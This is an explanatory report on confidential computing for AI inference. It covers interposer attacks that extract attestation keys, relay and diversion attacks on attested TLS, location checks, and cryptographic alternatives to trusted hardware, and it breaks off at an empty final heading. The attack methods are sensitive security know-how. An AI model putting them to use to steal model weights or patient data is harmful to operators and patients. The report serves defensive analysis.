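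The theft and the fraud can therefore happen on different machines. A thief can buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to deceive the model company's key service without going near the hospital's operator.

An attacker who can forge processor attestation can also defeat GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed the checks while running a notebook service and a language model front end with no TEE protection. A GPU report proves only that some GPU is in confidential mode. The verifier relies on software inside the CVM to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work, and an attacker with a forged processor report can replace that software.

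In some networks, compromising a single machine exposes all the protected data, even if that machine's attestation key stays safe. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, shares one master key among all its validators. Chuang and colleagues took a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. The hospital's service has a similar weakness, because every approved CVM receives the same weight key. Separate keys for each server would not help much, since each server must still hold the complete model. The model company limits its exposure mainly by running the model in fewer places.

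### Memory inside the GPU package

All four attacks target memory modules that plug into the motherboard. An H100's memory sits inside the same package as the GPU chip, with no slot between them where an attacker could insert a device, and none of the four attacks read it. This helps protect the weights and the KV cache once they are on the GPU.

Research on in-package attacks is at an earlier stage. Semiconductor Engineering (2026) describes an experiment on chiplets, which are small chips that share a package. One chiplet, originally meant for wireless communication, picked up signals related to its neighbour's activity. The experiment did not recover the contents of a GPU's memory.

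But the weights and the notes pass through the processor's memory on their way to the GPU, and so do the keys that protect the connection. An attacker who forges attestation can have the weights delivered to an ordinary GPU instead of the protected one.

### Why the memory encryption is hard to repair

Intel once sold stronger protection in SGX on consumer processors, which used encryption that changed with every write and resisted this class of attack. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues describe the change as trading security for capacity, which rose from 512 megabytes of encrypted memory to a terabyte.

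Guaranteeing freshness for a terabyte of memory would take 128 gigabytes of version counters, at 8 bytes for each 64-byte line. The counters don't fit on the chip, so they have to be in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore old ones. The processor therefore needs counters for the counters, and so on up to a single value that it stores internally. If each counter covers eight below it, the chain has 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. With a small memory, most of the upper levels can fit in the processor's cache, but with a large one, the processor often has to fetch them, which adds memory accesses to ordinary reads and writes.

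Existing servers will not get this protection. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption engine with a microcode update, and they expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Researchers quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security suggested that software can protect small secrets by pairing every 64 bits of data with a 64-bit counter before encryption. This doubles the memory needed, which is acceptable for a signing key but not for a large model. It also does not stop an attacker from discarding writes.

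Even perfect encryption of memory contents would leave the addresses exposed. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues used the unencrypted address lines to reconstruct an enclave's memory access patterns. A tokenizer whose access patterns leak information to the hypervisor could also leak it to a device on the bus.

### Revoking keys and proving location

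A vendor can revoke a stolen attestation key, after which verifiers should reject reports signed with it, but someone has to discover the theft first. A passive device alters no data, so the theft is easy to miss unless the operator notices a slower memory bus or finds the device. The vendor also can't revoke every key that could be stolen, because that would end attestation for whole generations of processors.

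A verifier can instead check where the processor is. In *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out that an attestation report does not name the operator. They propose that cloud providers publish the unique identifiers of their processors, so that users can compare them with the identifier in the report. *TEE Anchor* explains that this works even against a stolen key, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. An attacker who steals a key from a server at home can therefore forge the measurement, but not the identifier of a server in a guarded data centre.

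Several schemes build on this idea.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Platforms | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Intended for cloud providers only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX, TDX | Tied to Intel's identifiers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Prototype on TDX | Adds the TPM to the TCB; about 300–550 ms per TPM report |
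| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Not stated | Costly registration, such as physical witnessing |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP; CCA in emulation | Depends on that organisation's guards |

*Proof of Cloud* presents Data Center Execution Assurance, a design that addresses relay attacks, in which a dishonest host runs the CVM on its own machine and forwards TPM requests to an honest machine in the cloud. The verifier compares the startup measurements from the TPM with those from TDX, and on rented bare-metal servers the CVM's report also includes a hash of the TPM's key. The security proof assumes that the attacker cannot forge hardware signatures. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge them, so a verifier should also check the processor's identifier.

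*TEE Anchor* adds only about 5 milliseconds to verification and lets an organisation withdraw its approval of a chip without waiting for the vendor. The organisation needs to do this whenever it sells or retires a machine. It should also reset new machines where the platform allows, because someone could have stolen a key before delivery and might use it after the organisation approves the chip.

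Location checks fail if an attacker can steal a key from the guarded building without entering it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* shows that software alone can extract the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A remote intruder could then forge reports with an approved identifier. NVIDIA still lists Milan for confidential containers, but the model company has good reason to exclude it.

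### A large cloud, a rented room and a stranger's server

The vendors' reply that servers belong in guarded buildings is strongest for a large cloud provider. Such a provider has a reputation to lose, can separate technicians from administrators, and can sign the identifiers of its own processors. The hospital gets substantial protection there from remote intruders and most employees. The provider's signature lets the hospital identify the company it is trusting, but the hospital still has to trust that company and any state that can give it orders.

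In a rented server room, a small hosting firm may own the server while a landlord guards the building and employs the technicians. The firm can sign the processor's identifier, but this shows little beyond ownership, including who can open the cabinet. The firm needs its own locks, cameras and inspections. Fitting an interposer normally means shutting the server down, and the CVM must pass attestation again after a restart. The key service could therefore withhold the weights after any unplanned restart until someone trustworthy has inspected the machine. This policy would not catch a device planted before the server arrived.

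Decentralized networks pay strangers to contribute their computers, so by design those strangers have physical access to the servers. The Hacker News reported that the WireTap attack could expose confidential transactions on networks such as Phala and Secret. It also reported that Intel advises running servers in secure physical environments.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI computing network whose hardware providers are anonymous and unverified. Two of the paper's authors work at Intel, and the others work at Manifold Labs, which runs the network. The disk of each confidential virtual machine (CVM) stays encrypted until attestation succeeds. The network binds each CVM to its provider's IP address and repeats attestation about every 72 minutes. Each attestation uses a new nonce and includes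 the GPU's report inside the processor's report.

These measures make it harder to copy a disk to another machine or reuse an old report, but they do not stop the owner from attaching a device to the memory bus. An owner with a stolen certification key could sign a new report for every nonce and send it from the expected internet address. The owner can also work in private with no time limit, while a data-centre technician has only a few minutes and may be on camera.

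Proof of location cannot make this arrangement safe, because the server is not in a guarded place. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. A network with either measure admits only machines that someone has vouched for, so its hosts are no longer strangers. Without such a check, the hospital should not send patient notes to the network, and the model company should not send it weights it needs to keep secret.

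## What attestation proves, and common misreadings of the guarantee

A server owner with a stolen attestation key can sign reports that pass every cryptographic check, so a valid report alone cannot show that a server is safe. Let m be the measurement, v the firmware version, i the chip's identifier and d the report data, a short field that the software in the TEE fills in itself. A verifier who checks the signature and the vendor's certificates learns that

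a key certified by the vendor signed (m, v, i, d).

If the hardware also worked as designed, the report came from a TEE that ran on chip i with firmware v and had started with code whose hash is m. The hospital needs at least five more premises to conclude that its notes are safe.

| Further premise | If it is false | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has stolen the signing key | A machine with no TEE can pass | Revocation lists, a check of the chip's identifier |
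| The measurement covers all the code | Unmeasured code can copy the notes | Measurements of every stage up to the inference server |
| The measured code is sound | The approved program leaks the notes | Source review, a reproducible build |
| The report belongs to this connection | The hospital checks one machine and sends its notes to another | A nonce and a link to the session's keys |
| The policy rejects old firmware | A genuine chip with a known flaw passes | A minimum version, raised after each fix |

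An attestation report can be accurate but incomplete. The hardware hashes the memory that the host hands over at launch, but ANSSI points out that a TEE can gain memory pages after startup, and that the report does not reflect their contents. The usual remedy is startup code that verifies each later stage before running it, although ANSSI found that this checking usually stops once the operating system's kernel has started, before the application loads.

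The first premise also depends on what happens before the report is generated. Sardar, in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, added the platform's initialisation phase to a formal model of attestation. Integrity, freshness and secrecy then all failed for the TCB that Intel claims. Models of the attestation protocol alone could not have revealed these failures.

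### Checking one machine and connecting to another

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led the 2026 work on whether a report belongs to the connection, which uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind HTTPS. In the TLS 1.3 Diffie-Hellman exchange, the client and server choose secret numbers x and y, send each other gˣ and gʸ, and derive the session's encryption keys from gˣʸ, which only they can compute. The server also signs the exchange with its certificate's private key, so the client knows whose server it has reached.

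Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this exchange. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) examines Intel's version, RA-TLS, and a draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The analysis used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks while assuming that nobody can break the encryption itself. The paper reports that version 8 of the draft broke server authentication.

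Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) explain why in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. Both designs send the attestation report instead of the certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. In what they call a diversion attack, an attacker on the network can redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE.

If the other machine's TEE is intact, the approved code still processes the notes. *TEE Anchor* therefore argues that diversion is a threat only when the attacker can physically attack the other machine. A hospital might still object if it has promised patients that their notes will stay with a particular operator or in a particular country. The danger is much greater if the attacker has stolen an attestation key, because one compromised chip anywhere then endangers every connection of this kind.

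In October 2025, ANSSI named RA-TLS as an example of an open protocol that providers should adopt. A later IETF draft on use cases recommends that attestation complement ordinary authentication instead of replacing it, and that the evidence include an identifier for the machine.

### The relay attack and CVE-2026-33697

Fixing diversion does not stop a relay attack, in which the attacker passes the client's attestation request to a genuine server and presents the genuine report as its own. Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform for AI, was vulnerable. As Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain in *TLS and TEEs*, its server created a new key pair for each connection and set

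d = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce).

The client's reasoning was then:

1. Approved code in a TEE put this public key in its report.
2. The other end of this connection signed the handshake with the matching private key.
3. Therefore the other end is that TEE.

The conclusion follows only if nobody outside the TEE has the private key. An attacker with a copy can choose their own y, sign the handshake with the stolen key and attach the genuine report. They can then read the hospital's notes and forward them to the real server, so the hospital gets a correct summary and notices nothing. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

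Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet tested seven choices for d, including nonces, the server's public key and combinations of these. They defined three levels of binding, which link the report to gˣʸ, to the keys that encrypt the handshake, or to the keys that encrypt the application's data. Each level implies the ones before it. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported that none of the seven reached even the first level. Part of the difficulty is that these designs produce the report during the handshake, before the keys for the application's data exist.

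Stealing the key is difficult. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* states that an attacker must first extract the private key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in speculative execution. An attacker who can read all of the CVM's memory doesn't need a relay, because the notes are in that memory too. The relay matters more when an attacker can obtain a short key but not large amounts of text. Because Cocos AI used fresh keys, the attacker had to get the key during the handshake.

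An attacker can also guess a weak key without extracting it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. The attestation report would be valid even if software had used those numbers to create a guessable key.

Their draft, which the IETF has not endorsed, covers several products.

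| Product | Published advisories | State in September 2026, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | CVE-2026-33697, rated 7.5 out of 10; two more in August, rated 9.1 | Among the affected products |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's proof of concept | None listed | Archived in July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Relay attack, rated 7.4 | Still vulnerable |
| Privasys | Several, mostly rated 7.4 | Attestation moved to after the handshake |
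| Meta's AI service | None listed | Still vulnerable |

The official CVE record lists only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) instead linked the CVE to Meta and Edgeless Systems, and described diversion and relay as one attack. The researchers did analyse Meta's service, however. Sardar adds that Trail of Bits' earlier audit of that service missed the relay attack and used no formal methods.

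Severity scores are a poor guide. Sardar and colleagues compare the 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several attacks on the hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. But TEE.fail has no score because the vendors exclude physical attacks, even though physical access is one way to get the key that a relay attack needs.

### How to tie a report to a connection

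Sardar's main remedy is to attest after the handshake. The hospital and the server each derive a value from the finished session's keys, and the server includes it in d. An attacker in the middle has one session with the hospital and another with the genuine server, so the values differ and the hospital rejects the report. The hospital must not send its notes until this check succeeds. As of July, Sardar knew of no attack on this method, but a formal proof was still under way (*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, 2026). The IETF's SEAT group, which works on attested TLS, had formal analysis in its charter by April. According to Sardar (2026), this was a first for the IETF.

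TLSLatch, a system by Gu, Chen and colleagues, attests the server's gʸ for the current connection and blocks the client's outgoing data until verification succeeds. An attacker with a stolen certificate key would therefore also need the secret y for that session. TLSLatch requires no changes to the application. On a server with Hygon CSV, another CVM technology, small requests finished 57 to 66 percent faster than with an existing gateway that wraps one TLS connection inside another. The design still assumes that nobody can forge the attestation report.

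Cocos AI chose to keep attestation inside the handshake. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic announced a redesign that reaches the second level of binding. One of the company's August advisories concerned a simpler mistake. Its software could accept an AMD report with an empty d, which skips the comparison that even a sound protocol depends on.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) proposes attesting each enclave before giving it a shared secret, which the two ends then use to set up their connection. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells this design. The design stops an impostor that cannot pass attestation, but a machine with a forged report would receive the secret, and an attacker who extracted the secret from one enclave could use it elsewhere. The design also suits connections between two enclaves better than connections from a hospital whose own computers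 are outside any TEE.

### Six misreadings

An operator can still learn about a workload when its memory is encrypted, because the host controls scheduling and memory. Researchers have recovered prompts from memory access patterns alone. According to ANSSI, a host can also interrupt an enclave after single instructions to follow its work, and researchers have obtained information despite countermeasures against this. ANSSI says providers often present confidential computing as giving remote workloads the same confidentiality and integrity as a local setup, but a server in the hospital's own guarded room does not have a hostile host with these powers.

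Attestation also does not show that code is trustworthy, because a hash identifies a program without evaluating it. WhatsApp's faulty log filter, for example, would have had the same hash at every check. NVIDIA's assurance that "The data is secure" omits the condition that the measured code must be sound.

Customers can avoid trusting the cloud provider only if it supplies none of the code inside the TEE, holds none of the keys and cannot attack the hardware. In practice, providers often supply some of the code and hold the keys, so NVIDIA's phrase "zero-trust architecture" can mislead customers who take it to mean they no longer need to trust the provider at all. A hospital might prefer a sealed hardware device that checks attestation before it uses a key, but in October 2025 ANSSI found no such device available.

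This misreading also affects public policy, because vendors promote confidential computing as a way for European organisations to use foreign clouds. Sardar and colleagues quote a spokesperson for Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, who said that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty". The agency's reason was that organisations would still depend on outside services, such as identity and key management.

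Another misreading is that users can check any service sold as "confidential". ANSSI uses the term "confidential services" for shared services that a provider says it runs in enclaves or CVMs. The provider still controls such a service, and ANSSI says users can never meaningfully attest it. To check a service, users would need to receive evidence and be able to compare it with code that someone independent has examined. ANSSI advises treating a confidential service with the same caution as the ordinary version and regarding the TEE as good practice on the provider's side.

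ANSSI's "never" is too strong for some AI services. WhatsApp's app checks attestation against a public record of approved software, Alibaba publishes client software for its confidential model service, and Apple combines hardware attestation with software transparency for Private Cloud Compute. These measures give outsiders something to inspect. But most users rely on the provider's own app to perform the check and cannot choose which code the service runs. Meta's promise that nobody, including Meta, can access messages in WhatsApp's service therefore depends on outside reviewers as well as the hardware.

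A TEE does not make a model's behaviour safe, though names such as NVIDIA's "Secure AI" can give that impression. Suppose the hospital's model leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary. The patient may receive the wrong drug even if the attestation report correctly identifies the weights and the inference server. Establishing that the approved model behaves well when it runs unaltered requires testing the model itself. Sardar and colleagues similarly argue that evidence of an AI agent's technical state does not show whether its permissions are appropriate, who is responsible for its actions or whether anyone can still intervene.

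The opposite mistake is to treat one published attack as proof that the technology is worthless. Van Lare objects to the headline claim that confidential computing's "core trust mechanism is broken", because Sardar's group assumed that the hardware was sound and attacked one way of using its reports. An attack would make the technology worthless only if every attacker the customer fears could carry it out. Another customer on the same server, for example, usually cannot intercept the hospital's connection and extract a private key from its CVM.

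### ANSSI's verdict

ANSSI rates confidential computing as useful defence in depth, an extra layer that makes attacks harder. It recommends CVMs wherever they are available, even for customers who do not use attestation, because they still hinder direct memory reads by an administrator. But it judges the technology insufficient against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator.

This verdict is compatible with ANSSI's view that protection from the host is the technology's core value, because the protection depends on how much effort the attacker makes. An administrator who simply dumps a virtual machine's memory gets ciphertext. An administrator who targets the hospital can study its software, alter startup code that the hospital cannot check, and use a known attack before the operator installs the fix. ANSSI bases its verdict on ten years of repeated attacks, the lack of certification,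 and the difficulty of attesting all the code in a cloud. It also warns that customers must often choose between their own error-prone software and products they cannot verify.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says that confidential computing alone does not meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, its certification framework for cloud providers. That section covers protection from non-European law, so a foreign provider cannot satisfy it just by encrypting its customers' memory.

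### The case for a higher rating

Those who rate the protection higher argue that most known failures can be repaired. Van Lare argues that the hardware and the signed reports are sound but that engineers sometimes combine them badly. The relay attack fits this view, since a better protocol can address it without new chips. ANSSI itself says customers can already build a fully attested startup chain on bare-metal servers, though it takes expert work. Cloud providers could remove that objection by publishing their virtual firmware and letting customers replace it.

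Miladinovic and colleagues stress that a relay attack is difficult because the attacker must both break the TEE's isolation and intercept the network connection, and a fresh key for each connection gives the attacker less time. Their claim that forging a report requires a key burned into the processor is less convincing, because the TEE.fail researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from memory.

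Checks of the chip's identifier, such as *TEE Anchor*, improve protection against outsiders and dishonest hosts elsewhere who hold a stolen key. They cannot address ANSSI's concern about a hostile provider, because they rely on the provider's own guards.

The benefit of a CVM depends on where the notes would otherwise be. An administrator of an ordinary cloud server can read them with standard tools, so a hospital that already rents such a server gains a lot from a well-configured CVM. A hospital that keeps its notes on its own well-guarded hardware would take on new risks by moving them to a provider it distrusts, and a valid attestation report does not justify the move.

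## Trust in hardware compared with trust in cryptography

A hospital that distrusts the provider's hardware could keep its notes encrypted even while the provider's computers work on them. Three cryptographic methods each supply part of what a TEE supplies, without relying on a chip to isolate anything:

- Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data. The hospital encrypts a note with its own key, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and only the hospital can decrypt the result.
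- Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits a computation among several parties so that none of them sees the whole input. It protects the input as long as the parties do not collude.
- A zero-knowledge proof lets whoever ran a computation show that the result is correct without revealing the secret parts.

| Method | Who cannot read the notes | Who cannot read the weights | Does it show that the right model ran? |
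|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Operator | Operator, hospital | Yes, through attestation |
| Homomorphic encryption | Anyone but the hospital | Hospital | No |
| MPC | Each party on its own | Each party on its own | Only in versions that catch cheating |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hospital's outside auditors, if the proof hides the input | Hospital | Yes |

Homomorphic encryption would keep the hospital's notes private but could expose the model company's weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the prompt is encrypted but the server works with unencrypted weights, so an outside operator could copy them. The model company could avoid this by running the service on its own machines. The hospital would have no reason to object, because the company still could not read the notes.

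Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the problem that a user cannot tell whether an answer came from the promised model or a cheaper substitute. Zero-knowledge proofs address this by having the provider commit to a model in advance and then prove that this model produced each response. They do not hide the user's input from the machine that runs the model.

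### Adding two numbers that nobody sees

MPC often relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. Suppose two wards have 12 and 30 infected patients, and the hospital wants two outside servers to add these numbers without learning them. The hospital and the servers keep only the last two digits of every sum.

The hospital picks 71 at random as server A's share of the first number. Server B gets 41, because 71 + 41 = 112, which leaves 12. For the second number, A gets 55 and B gets 75, because 55 + 75 = 130, which leaves 30. Each server adds its own shares:

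- A: 71 + 55 = 126, which leaves 26.
- B: 41 + 75 = 116, which leaves 16.

The hospital adds 26 and 16 and gets 42, the correct total. Server A cannot work out the first number from 71, because each value from 0 to 99 is equally likely. A faster computer would not help. But if A and B combine their shares, they can recover all the original numbers.

Multiplication is harder. If x = x₁ + x₂ and w = w₁ + w₂, where A holds the shares marked 1 and B those marked 2, then

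xw = x₁w₁ + x₁w₂ + x₂w₁ + x₂w₂.

The two middle terms combine numbers from different servers, so the servers must exchange disguised values. A language model does billions of multiplications, and functions such as softmax need more exchanges. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports traffic of about 285 gigabytes for the MPC system Iron and 60 gigabytes for BOLT, another MPC system.

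*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines MPC as guaranteeing that the parties learn nothing about one another's inputs beyond what the output reveals. MPC therefore does not prevent a customer from distilling the model from its answers.

### Measured costs

Homomorphic encryption is slow partly because each ciphertext supports only a limited number of multiplications in a row. The server must then run bootstrapping, a slow step that allows further multiplications. Generating text adds another difficulty, because the model uses each new token as input for the next one. Many systems send the encrypted result back to the customer after every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents AR-HE, which instead selects each token under encryption, so the customer can stay offline until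 the answer is complete. Generating one token with GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, takes 1,072 bootstraps.

For MPC, *From Models to Services* (2026) cites PUMA, the first system that anyone tested on a 7-billion-parameter model. The BumbleBee figure below comes from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. For proofs, *Sable* (2026) reports that Anthropic's FlashProve needs 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token. Llama 4 Maverick uses 16.15 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token, so

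0.56 × 10⁻¹² s × 16.15 × 10⁹ ≈ 0.009 s per token.

| Method | System and model | Hardware | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU TEE | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Four B200 GPUs | About 1.5% overhead |
| Homomorphic encryption | TurboFHE, Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 s to process a 128-token prompt |
| Homomorphic encryption | TurboFHE, Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 s for the same prompt |
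| Homomorphic encryption | AR-HE, GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | One H100 | 544 s per generated token, after 4,630 s for the prompt |
| MPC, three parties | PUMA, LLaMA-7B | Not stated | About 5 minutes per generated token |
| MPC, two parties | BumbleBee, LLaMA-7B | CPUs | About 8 minutes per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 and 24 CPU cores | About 9 ms per token, in addition to running the model |

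The TEE figure comes from Asad and Grunseid, whose employer, Confidential.ai, appears to sell this kind of service. The academic paper *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a somewhat higher overhead on the older H100, a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent.

At PUMA's speed, a 100-token summary would take more than eight hours. AR-HE would need over 16 hours with GPT-2 small, which would probably write a poor summary. TurboFHE's figures look much better, but they cover only reading the prompt, not writing an answer. The PUMA result dates from 2023, so it may overstate how long MPC takes now. *FuseFSS* (2026) presents a two-server system that runs on GPUs, but the system assumes that both servers follow the protocol and lets them see the shapes of the data.

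Proofs have become much faster to generate. In November 2025, *DiFR* cited a proof system that took 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B and called such methods impractical for production. A year later, FlashProve took 9 milliseconds per token, or about 9 seconds for a 1,024-token exchange on one GPU. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), FlashProve's proving time is still 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same prompt.

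### What each method assumes and how it fails

Song objects that TEE attestation moves the user's trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to side channels. Cryptographic methods also move trust, to the assumption that nobody can efficiently solve a certain mathematical problem or that certain parties have no reason to collude.

| | TEE | Homomorphic encryption | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof |
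|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The vendor and its chips are sound | A lattice problem is hard | The parties do not collude | Nobody can make a false proof |
| Would users notice a failure? | Often not | No | No | No |
| How much fails at once | One server, or a whole chip generation | Every user of the same parameters | Everyone served by those parties | Every user of the proof system |
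| Repair | New firmware, sometimes new chips | New parameters | New parties | New proof system |
| Could recorded data leak later? | Yes, if the connection's key exchange fails | Yes, every stored ciphertext | Yes, if the parties kept their shares | Possibly the weights |

None of the four methods reliably warns its users when it fails. An attacker who reads a server's memory bus, solves the lattice problem or persuades two MPC parties to pool their shares can do so without changing the results users receive.

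The methods differ more in how far the damage spreads. An interposer exposes the notes on one server, whereas a mathematical breakthrough against homomorphic encryption would affect every hospital that used the same parameters. Such a breakthrough would also expose old notes, because a server could have kept every ciphertext it received, and new parameters would protect only new notes. MPC also leaves old notes at risk, since the hospital cannot confirm that former partners deleted their shares.

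Homomorphic encryption gives the operator far fewer ways to attack than trusted hardware does. An interposer would capture ciphertext that the server itself cannot decrypt. Memory accesses would not reveal the text either, because the server performs the same operations for every prompt of a given length.

### What encryption and proofs leave open

Homomorphic encryption does not guarantee that a computation is correct, because it lets a server change encrypted values without knowing them. If a ciphertext contains a dose of 5 milligrams, the server can add 5 to it, and the hospital will decrypt 10 without any warning. The server could also run a smaller model to save money. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) treats privacy and verification as separate goals, but argues that a method for private inference can reduce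 the overhead of verification.

Cryptographic proofs have limits too. FlashProve proves the computation of an integer version of the model, while commercial servers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Song warns that an honest provider might therefore be unable to prove an answer its server gave. FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking random samples of the actual computation, but at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

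Cryptography also requires trust in the data owner's computer, not only in mathematics. The hospital's own computer holds the decryption key, so malware there can read every note. Some designs rely on the data owner's computer for more than this. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), it re-encrypts intermediate results during the run. It worked for 956 seconds, compared with 5,639 for the provider. The data owner might also learn something about the model from those intermediate results.

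Developers must also choose safe parameters. *Cachemir* (2026), another system for encrypted inference, uses polynomials of degree 65,536 and a 1,763-bit modulus, which gives 128-bit security under the field's standard. A larger modulus allows more multiplications before bootstrapping but weakens the encryption unless the degree also rises. A developer trying to increase speed could therefore weaken the encryption without causing any visible error.

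### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so a software patch cannot remove them. The companies did not name any algorithm. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies urged a faster move to those standards.

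A TEE relies on cryptography as well as hardware, so the statement is not a reason to trust hardware instead of cryptography. Vendors sign attestation certificates, the CVM and the GPU agree on a key through Diffie-Hellman, and the hospital's connection uses HTTPS. The advice to switch to post-quantum standards suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods these standards replace, which would include the kinds TEEs use. Memory encryption uses a secret key instead, and the statement doesn't indicate a problem with it.

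An attacker who could forge a vendor's signatures could do far more damage than one who stole a key from a single chip. They could create a certificate for any chip, including one in a guarded data centre, so checking the chip's identifier would no longer help. A broken key exchange would be worse in that it would expose past traffic. The host can read the encrypted traffic between the CVM and the GPU, and could store it until someone can decrypt it. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives this danger as the reason why replacing key exchange is more urgent than replacing signatures.

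Ryan notes that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum key exchange, so the hospital can require it now for the connection to the CVM. But it has to wait for the chip makers to replace the cryptography in attestation and in the GPU link. Some of the keys involved are fused into the chips, so existing servers may never get a full replacement for that cryptography.

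A separate Anthropic result, from November, bears more directly on homomorphic encryption. It is a quantum algorithm for structured lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE, the kind of problem on which most homomorphic encryption of language models relies. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives its running time for lattices of fixed rank as

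n^O(log n),

where n is the degree. The algorithm is hopelessly slow against NIST's standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what it needs for their smallest versions.

The concern is how slowly the computation needed for the attack grows with n. ML-KEM keeps n at 256, whereas TurboFHE and Cachemir use 65,536. With everything else fixed, that increase multiplies the exponent of an ordinary exponential attack by 256, but the new attack's exponent grows like (log₂ n)², so it rises only fourfold, from 64 to 256. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that the computation needed also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank. This helps ML-KEM, which gains security by raising the rank, more than it helps Ring-LWE, which has a low rank.

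CIRG did not assess homomorphic encryption, and none of this is a practical attack on it. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and a hospital that uploads encrypted genetic data today needs the encryption to stay secure for the patients' lifetimes.

### Combining hardware and cryptography

Each combination is worth its cost only if it stops an attacker whom the hospital or the model company actually fears.

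**Secret sharing across TEE vendors.** The hospital could split each note between an Intel CVM at one operator and an AMD CVM at another, which would then run the model together using MPC. A flaw in one vendor's chips or an interposer at one operator would no longer reveal the notes. If each side had a 5 percent chance of compromise and the two were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.25 percent. They are not fully independent, because TEE.fail attacked both Intel and AMD machines with the same kind of device, and a single government could give orders to both companies. The hospital would also incur the full overhead of MPC.

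A model company can apply secret sharing to its weight key only, which adds almost no overhead. It splits the key between two independent key services, each of which checks attestation before releasing its share. A dishonest employee at one service then cannot give away the key. The operator can still attack the server, because the CVM must reassemble the complete key to decrypt the weights.

When homomorphic encryption runs inside a TEE, the TEE hides the model weights from the operator, and the encryption hides the notes from everyone but the hospital. If the TEE fails, the attacker gets the weights but not the notes. An operator with physical access is therefore still a threat to the model company, but no longer to the hospital. The service would be as slow as with homomorphic encryption alone.

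Using a cryptographic proof in addition to a TEE would stop an attacker with a stolen attestation key from passing off a cheaper model as the approved one, because the proof does not depend on the chip. The attacker could still read the notes. Doctors would not have to wait for the proof, because the server can produce it after sending the summary. The hospital could also request proofs for only a random sample of summaries.

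### Which method suits the hospital

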